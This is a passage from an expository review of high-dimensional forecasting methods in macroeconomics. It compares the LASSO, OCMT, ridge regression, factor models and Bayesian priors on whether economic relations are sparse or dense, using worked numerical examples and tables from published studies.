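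Pesaran and Smith forecast UK inflation for the first quarter of 2020 through the first quarter of 2023. They used the LASSO and a method based on separate tests of each predictor, and added common factors from a wider set of series. They conclude that small models do well and that forecasters should include global variables. The economy clearly changed over this period. In February 2022, when the latest inflation figure was 5.4 percent, the Bank of England forecast a peak of 7.1 percent and a rate of 5.5 percent in the first quarter of 2023. The actual rate in that quarter was 10.2 percent.

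Thirteen quarters of selection results are too few to show when the change happened. The first and last estimation samples end only three years apart, and the selected set also depends on the forecast horizon, since each horizon has its own regression. Pesaran and Smith keep some predictors, such as past inflation, in the model at every horizon without a penalty, which at least prevents the most obvious ones from dropping in and out.

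### Selecting on all the data and down-weighting later

Pesaran and Smith also ask whether a forecaster should select variables and estimate the forecasting equation on the same sample. A rolling window uses only recent data for both. Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, argue for selecting variables on the full sample with equal weights and down-weighting older observations only when estimating the forecasting equation.

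Chudik and colleagues' selection method, OCMT (one covariate at a time multiple testing), regresses the outcome on each candidate separately and keeps those with significant coefficients, using a cutoff that allows for the number of tests. If the coefficients and the correlations between predictors change over time, each regression estimates an average effect over the sample. They prove that, in large samples, OCMT excludes every predictor whose average effect in these regressions is zero or shrinks fast enough to count as noise, and keeps every predictor whose average coefficient is not too close to zero. It also keeps predictors that are merely correlated with those that matter, and the proof assumes their number does not grow too fast.

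Down-weighting older months makes a relevant predictor harder to select. Suppose there are 480 months of data, 100 uncorrelated candidate predictors and a noise variance of one. A predictor is selected if its estimated coefficient is more than 3.48 standard errors from zero, a cutoff that allows for 100 tests at the 5 percent level. If each month gets 0.98 times the weight of the next, the effective sample falls to 99 observations. The table gives the approximate probability of selecting a predictor.

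| Coefficient over the 480 months | Equal weights | Recent data weighted more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 throughout | 82% | 7% |
| 0 in the first half, 0.4 in the second | 82% | 68% |
| 0.4 in the first half, 0 in the second | 82% | under 1% |
| 0, then 0.4 in the last 120 months | 10% | 56% |
| 0.3 in the first half, −0.3 in the second | under 1% | 29% |

Equal weights do better even for a predictor that began to matter only halfway through. They also keep the predictor that has stopped mattering, but this adds little to the expected loss. The weighted regression in the second step gives that predictor a coefficient close to zero, and estimating it adds about 1/99, or 0.01, to the loss. Leaving out the predictor with a constant coefficient of 0.2 adds 0.04.

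The argument is weakest for the last two rows. A predictor that has only recently begun to matter has a small average effect, and one whose coefficient has changed sign may have an average effect of zero, so selection on the full sample misses both. Chudik and colleagues define a relevant predictor by its average effect, so their guarantee does not cover a predictor whose average effect is zero.

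In their simulations, OCMT with down-weighting only at the estimation stage forecast better than the LASSO and the adaptive LASSO in many settings. They also forecast monthly returns on 28 stocks in the Dow Jones index, quarterly output growth in 33 countries, and euro-area growth from the forecasts of 25 professionals. In these applications, down-weighting at the selection stage made OCMT's forecasts worse. OCMT without down-weighting at that stage was more accurate overall than the LASSO, the adaptive LASSO and boosting, a method that builds the forecast in many small steps.

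The comparison of weighting schemes applies directly only to OCMT. Chudik and colleagues know of no theory on how the LASSO selects variables when coefficients change. The LASSO also selects and estimates in one step, so it can't use old data for one and not the other. A forecaster can separate the steps by running the LASSO on the whole sample and refitting the selected predictors with weighted least squares. The sample-size argument should carry over to this procedure, because λ also has to rise when the effective sample shrinks. OCMT has a further advantage when two predictors are nearly identical. It tests them separately and tends to keep both, so it is less likely to swap one for the other between windows.

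### Tests that would separate the causes

The most direct way to test whether the changes matter is to compare forecasts made with and without them. One set of forecasts keeps the variables selected in the first window and re-estimates only their coefficients in later windows. The other repeats the selection in every window. A Diebold–Mariano test then compares their accuracy. If repeating the selection improves the forecasts, some of the changes in the selected variables followed changes in the economy. If accuracy is the same, they came from noise, from swaps between substitutes, or from shifts in the economy too small to help. With few forecasts, the test will often miss a real difference.

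A simulated economy in which nothing changes gives a benchmark for the number of changes:

1. Estimate one model with constant coefficients on the whole sample.
2. Keep the actual predictors, and create artificial outcomes from the model and from its residuals, drawn in blocks. If the model contains lags of the outcome, build the series month by month.
3. Run the whole rolling procedure on the artificial data, including the choice of λ, and count how many predictors change status between windows that do not overlap.
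4. Repeat this many times and compare the actual count with the simulated ones.

The simulation uses the real predictors, so it reproduces their persistence, their near-duplicates and any changes in the correlations between them. If the actual count is higher than 95 percent of the simulated counts, that is therefore evidence that the coefficients or the noise have changed. The result depends on the model in the first step, because how often variables enter and leave the selection depends on how many coefficients lie near the cutoff. A LASSO fit sets most weak coefficients to zero, which removes many of the predictors that would enter and leave. Repeating the simulation with a model that keeps them would be safer.

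The checks have different expected results for each cause:

| Cause | Same λ in all windows | Near-duplicates grouped | Forecasts from the frozen set | Count against the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-tuning of λ | Most changes disappear | Changes remain | About as accurate | Normal |
| Flickering at the cutoff | Changes remain | Changes remain | About as accurate | Normal |
| Substitutes | Changes remain | Most changes disappear | About as accurate | Normal |
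| Persistence | Changes remain | Changes remain | About as accurate | Normal |
| Break in the coefficients | Changes remain | Changes remain | Less accurate | High |

For a single predictor, it is better to test for a change in the coefficient than for a change in selection. The forecaster can compute the debiased LASSO estimate of the full-model coefficient in two windows that do not overlap and test the difference, which avoids the cutoff. With two 240-month windows, a noise variance of one and a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others, the difference has a standard error of 0.09. The coefficient must change by about 0.26 for a 5 percent test to detect it with 80 percent probability, or by about 0.39 if the forecaster tests all 100 candidates and corrects for the number of tests. Forty years of monthly data can therefore reveal a large break in a predictor's coefficient. But a predictor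 that explains 1 percent of the variance has a coefficient of only about 0.1, so these tests could fail to detect that it has started or stopped mattering.

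## Are a few predictors enough, or do many matter a little?

Twenty uncorrelated predictors that each explain 1 percent of the variance together explain a fifth of it. But with forty years of monthly data, a test that allows for 100 candidates detects a given one of them only about 10 percent of the time. The LASSO would drop most of them, and the debiased LASSO and double selection would be unreliable because they require a sparse relation. Some economists argue that dense relations are the usual case, and that forecasters should shrink the coefficients of all the predictors rather than select a few.

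### A prior that allows for both

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built a model that can turn out either sparse or dense. They start with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown coefficients, and update it with the data to get a posterior. Under the prior, each coefficient is exactly zero with probability 1 − q. Otherwise it comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², where σ² is the noise variance. A low q with a high γ² describes a sparse relation, and a high q with a low γ² describes a dense one.

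They gave q a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and did the same for the share of variance that the predictors explain, which with k standardised predictors is

qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1).

Suppose 130 candidate predictors together explain a quarter of the variance. If five of them matter, a typical non-zero coefficient is about 0.26 noise standard deviations, and if all 130 matter, it is about 0.05. The prior allows for both cases. Giannone and colleagues estimated the model on six well-known datasets.

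| Outcome | Candidates | Observations | Posterior for q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Peaks near 0.23 |
| Growth across countries | 60 | 90 countries | Favours all predictors |
| US equity premium | 16 | 68 years | Close to the prior |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Peaks between 0 and 1 |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Close to zero |
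| US court rulings on property seizures | 138 | 312 | Favours all predictors |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. One control, income squared, was in the model in 65 percent of the posterior draws, and the next most frequent was in about 10 percent. For industrial production, the best models had about 30 predictors, but the data did not identify which 30, and the posterior did not systematically exclude any candidate.

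To check that their method is not biased toward large models, Giannone and colleagues simulated 200 observations of 100 correlated predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. The posterior mode of q was close to the truth when the predictors explained 25 or 50 percent of the variance. When they explained only 5 percent, it was usually near zero, so the method tended to overstate sparsity. A LASSO with the theory-based penalty kept far too few predictors when all 100 mattered. Giannone and colleagues also found that their method could understate sparsity when a few relevant predictors are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones that can jointly stand in for them.

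They then compared forecasts. For industrial production, they estimated the model on data up to 1969, forecast the next twelve months, and repeated this 45 times, adding a year of data each time. An average over models of all sizes generally forecast better than an average over models with at most five or ten predictors, except for the murder data. Picking the single best small model was typically worse still, and the LASSO and its variants beat the average over all sizes in only a few cases, by small margins. Part of that average's advantage over the single model and the LASSO comes from averaging itself, which would also help if only a few predictors mattered but the data could not show which. Comparing it with the average over small models therefore gives better evidence that many predictors matter than comparing it with the LASSO.

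### The reply about the prior

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, Fava and Lopes (2020) argue that the prior pushes the results towards dense models. A model that includes a useless predictor with a coefficient near zero fits almost as well as one that excludes it, so the posterior includes such predictors too often. They added two columns of random numbers to five of the six datasets and re-estimated the model.

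| Dataset | First random predictor included | Second random predictor included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder rates | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Industrial production | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| Court rulings | 20.0% | 18.7% |
| Growth across countries | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| Equity premium | 71.0% | 48.4% |

They also replaced the normal distribution for the non-zero coefficients with a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows a few large coefficients among many small ones. With this change, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production were in the model more than half the time. For the court rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30 out of 138.

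The equity premium result is weak evidence of bias towards density. With 68 observations, the posterior barely moved from a prior that includes each predictor half the time on average, so inclusion rates of 48 and 71 percent are unsurprising. Fava and Lopes also drew only one pair of random predictors for each dataset. The effect of changing the prior is harder to dismiss, because an economist could reasonably have chosen either prior, and the two lead to different conclusions about industrial production.

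Fava and Lopes say they do not contradict the conclusion that sparsity needs statistical evidence. They object to reading the inclusion probabilities as evidence of density. This objection does not affect the forecast comparisons, which do not depend on the interpretation of q.

### Recoding the variables

Whether a relation is sparse also depends on how the forecaster writes down the predictors. In the earlier example with two interest rates,

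0.5 × (long rate) − 0.4 × (short rate) = 0.1 × (long rate) + 0.4 × (long rate − short rate).

Least squares gives the same forecasts whether the forecaster enters the two rates or the long rate and the spread, but the LASSO does not. With λ = 0.07 and no sampling noise, it drops the short rate when given the two rates. When given the long rate and the spread, with the spread rescaled to variance one, it keeps both variables, and its forecast implies a coefficient of −0.27 on the short rate. The gap to the best linear forecast falls from 0.035 to 0.008.

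In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) measured how much such choices matter in three published studies. Each study had redundant control variables, so the researcher had to drop some, and least squares gives the same estimate whichever ones are dropped. Kolesár and colleagues varied which ones were dropped and otherwise repeated the original analysis.

| Effect studied | Published method | Range over equivalent codings | Standard error |
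| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion rate on violent crime | −0.160 | −0.216 to −0.109 | 0.09–0.12 |
| War casualties on Black workers' jobs | 0.548 | 0.242 to 0.657 | 0.13–0.17 |
| Moral values on the Trump vote | −1.921 | −2.120 to −1.840 | 0.93–0.95 |

The first and third studies used double selection with the LASSO, and the second used t-tests instead of the LASSO. Centring variables at a different value before squaring them also changed the estimates. When Kolesár and colleagues allowed any centring point within one standard deviation of the mean, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.24 to 0.11.

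They also explain why a coding chosen by habit is unlikely to be sparse. Suppose an outcome depends on whether a person is over 40. One indicator for "over 40" captures the effect, but with a separate indicator for each year of age, dozens of coefficients are non-zero. In an extreme example, they start from a relation with a single non-zero coefficient and replace 50 predictors with random combinations that contain the same information. The probability that the result is approximately sparse is about one in 10²¹. Nobody chooses predictors that way, but the calculation shows how rare sparse codings are among those that contain the same information.

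Forecasters constantly make such choices, between levels and changes, between monthly and annual growth, and between two rates and a spread. A forecaster who assumes sparsity therefore needs a reason to expect it for the particular list of predictors used.

Kolesár and colleagues, like Wüthrich and Zhu, recommend least squares on all the controls unless there are about as many controls as observations. Their advice therefore does not help in a short rolling window with many candidate predictors.

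### Good forecasts from wrong coefficients

The LASSO can forecast well even if economic relations are dense. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, explain this with a model in which a few unobserved variables drive both the outcome and all the predictors.

Suppose growth is the sum of business confidence and noise, each with variance one, and 100 surveys each measure confidence with an independent error of variance one. The best linear forecast gives every survey a coefficient of 1/101, or about 0.01. A forecaster who uses only ten of the surveys would give each a coefficient of 1/11, or about 0.09.

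| Surveys used | Coefficient on each | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1.09 |
| 0 | | 2.00 |

Ignoring 90 relevant predictors adds only 0.08 to the loss, because the other ten already measure confidence well. Any other ten would do equally well, so which ten the LASSO selects depends on noise and will change from window to window. The coefficients of the selected surveys are about nine times their full-model values, and the LASSO wrongly sets the other 90 to zero.

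All 100 coefficients are non-zero, but their absolute values sum to 100/101, and the sum stays below one however many surveys the forecaster adds. Bratsberg and colleagues prove that this sum stays bounded in their model if, as predictors are added, each unobserved variable affects a share of them that does not shrink to zero. The LASSO's prediction error then has a small bound, given a suitable λ and at least as many predictors as observations. Accuracy tests require small estimation risk, and this result shows that the risk can be small without sparsity. However, the bound applies to the error at the predictor values in the sample, and the motivating data are gene measurements, not time series.

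They also re-ran a textbook simulation with six observed and two unobserved variables, averaging over 100 repetitions. The elastic net's coefficients were much closer to the best linear coefficients, but the LASSO's forecasts were more accurate. Accurate LASSO forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the selected predictors are the ones that matter.

### Forecasting without selecting

Ridge regression gives near-duplicate predictors similar coefficients because it penalizes squared coefficients, and splitting a coefficient of 0.4 into two of 0.2 halves that penalty. The same split leaves the LASSO's penalty unchanged.

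A factor model condenses the predictors into a few principal components and uses those in an ordinary regression. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, describe how this method relates to ridge regression. The factor model keeps the first few components in full and discards the others, while ridge multiplies each component's contribution by d/(d + λ), where d is the component's variance. With λ = 5, a component with variance 50 keeps 91 percent of its contribution and one with variance 0.5 keeps 9 percent.

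Forecast averaging is a third option. Boot and Keijsers study random projections, in which the forecaster replaces the predictors with a few randomly weighted sums of them, runs least squares on the sums, and averages the forecasts over many random draws. In the Brazilian inflation study, averaged forecasts from small regressions mostly beat the LASSO.

Direct comparisons of the LASSO and ridge tend to show small differences. *Monetary Policy in the Media Spotlight* (2026) forecasts inflation and output growth with predictors built from news text. The table gives its root mean squared errors relative to a random walk.

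| Periods ahead | Inflation, LASSO | Inflation, ridge | Growth, LASSO | Growth, ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) say in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* that researchers forecasting the economy have mostly relied on ridge and factor models, because macroeconomic series move together so strongly. Shrinkage mattered a lot in their own forecasts of the monthly change in US unemployment, which used small neural networks, with linear regression as a special case, and a ridge-type penalty. For the median forecast, the amount of shrinkage that had done best in the validation years lowered the loss in the later test years by about 5 percent compared with a constant forecast,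 a gain of only 1.2 standard errors. Without shrinkage, the loss was 50 percent higher than the constant forecast's. Nonlinear models added little.

Among the dense methods, ridge-type shrinkage often beats a standard factor model. When Boot and Keijsers compared them on a large US panel, the factor model was the most accurate for about 10 percent of the series if the estimation window had more months than predictors, and for nearly 40 percent if it had a third as many months as predictors. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, estimate factors and then forecast with a form of ridge regression that gives similar predictions for months with similar factor values. This method beat the standard factor model for 92 to 99 percent of the monthly series. The gains were modest at short horizons, but more than half of the wins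 at long horizons were statistically significant.

Adding variable selection to a factor model may not improve its forecasts. *Factor-Driven Network Informed Restricted Vector Autoregression* (2025) forecasts US industrial production from 122 series, with a 480-month rolling window and eight factors. Adding a LASSO model for the movements that the factors leave unexplained did not improve the forecasts for 2000 to 2019.

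Sparse methods are still competitive in some settings. Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, run ridge regression repeatedly and divide each coefficient's penalty by the square of its previous estimate. Small coefficients get ever larger penalties and end at zero, while large ones are hardly shrunk. With uncorrelated predictors of variance one, a least-squares estimate z stays in the model if it is at least 2√λ in absolute value, and for positive z its final value is

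(z + √(z² − 4λ)) / 2.

With a cutoff of 0.30, the method shrinks an estimate of 0.90 to 0.87 and one of 0.35 to 0.27, whereas the LASSO shrinks them to 0.60 and 0.05. In forecasts of US inflation, the method did particularly well one month ahead. It was compared with other penalised regressions, so the result shows that the LASSO shrinks large coefficients too much, which would be a drawback whether or not the relation is sparse.

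### Intervals without a selected set

A factor model needs no correction for selection if the forecaster chooses the factors without looking at the outcome. Boot and Keijsers note that Bai and Ng derived the limiting distribution of factor forecasts in 2006, which allows an interval for the conditional mean. This result requires strong factors that affect most of the predictors. The model gives no interval for what a single survey adds to the others, because every survey enters through the same few factors. Intervals for the future value can be built from past forecast errors or by conformal methods, and both approaches work for any of these methods.

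Intervals for single coefficients are harder to construct. Carriero and colleagues point out that T observations can determine at most T linear combinations of the coefficients. With 130 predictors and 120 months, the data leave at least ten combinations undetermined, so the forecaster has to add an assumption. The debiased LASSO assumes sparsity. Lahiry and Tieplova (2026), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Time Series Regression Models*, allow any number of non-zero coefficients and instead make assumptions about the predictors.

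They show that ridge then shrinks all predictors with the same persistence by the same average factor, which the forecaster can calculate and undo. For predictors with no persistence, the debiased coefficient is

(ridge coefficient) / (1 − κm), where m = 1 / (κ + (T/p)/(1 + m))

and κ is the ridge penalty in their scaling. Suppose there are 120 months, 100 predictors with coefficients of 0.05 each, and a noise variance of one. The best penalty for forecasting is κ = 4, which gives m = 0.2, so ridge shrinks every coefficient to a fifth of its size on average and the correction multiplies it by five. The part of the other predictors' effects that ridge misses acts like extra noise with variance 0.2. The standard error is therefore √(1.2/120) = 0.10, less than half the 0.22 of least squares.

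The 95 percent interval is valid but extends about 0.20 on either side of an estimate centred on 0.05. It excludes zero in only 8 percent of samples, although every predictor matters. Ridge still lowers the expected forecast loss from 1.25 without predictors to 1.20. When many predictors each matter a little, a forecaster can gain accuracy from them even though their individual effects would rarely be detected with intervals this wide.

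Lahiry and Tieplova's assumptions do not fit most macroeconomic data. The predictors must be normal and independent of each other, with known persistence that takes only a few values. The errors must be independent over time and unrelated to the predictors at all dates, which rules out lagged outcomes as predictors. Independence between predictors is the most serious problem, since strong co-movement is the main reason to expect a dense relation. Lahiry and Tieplova describe their work as an initial step towards a theory for dependent data.

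### What would show that a relation is sparse or dense

The forecaster can compare the LASSO with ridge in the same rolling windows. Suppose there are 400 observations and 100 predictors that are uncorrelated in the sample, the noise variance is one, and each method uses its best penalty.

| True relation | LASSO loss | Ridge loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coefficient of 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| A hundred coefficients of 0.05 | 1.18 | 1.13 |

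If the LASSO forecasts clearly better than ridge, that is evidence that only a few predictors matter, and the reverse is evidence that many matter a little. But if the loss differences have the standard deviation of 0.60 used earlier, a test needs about 230 forecasts to detect the first gap with 80 percent probability and roughly 1,100 to detect the second. A tie is ambiguous, because the LASSO can forecast nearly as well as ridge even when every predictor matters, as it would in the example with 100 surveys.

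When there are fewer predictors than observations, a forecaster can check for sparsity with two tests from Kolesár and colleagues. The first compares residuals. If the relation is sparse, the LASSO should fit only slightly worse than least squares on all the predictors. The second compares the two methods' estimates of the same coefficient, which should differ by no more than sampling error can explain. The tests tended to reject sparsity in all three applications that Kolesár and colleagues studied, often for every coding of the predictors they tried.

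Sample size limits such tests. With a hundred coefficients of 0.05, a LASSO that drops all the predictors has a residual variance of about 1.25, against a true noise variance of one. With 400 observations, least squares estimates the noise variance with a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference is detectable. With 120 observations, the standard error is 0.32, and the forecaster cannot tell a sparse relation from a dense one.

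Forecasters who estimate the share of relevant predictors directly can use Fava and Lopes's checks, repeating the estimation with a heavy-tailed prior and adding noise predictors. For time series, the noise predictors should be shifted copies of the real ones. If the copies enter the model about as often as the real predictors, the inclusion probabilities are not evidence that either few or many predictors matter. A sparse result also needs checking under the obvious alternative codings of the predictors, such as spreads in place of pairs of rates, because the LASSO may select a few variables under one coding and dozens under another.
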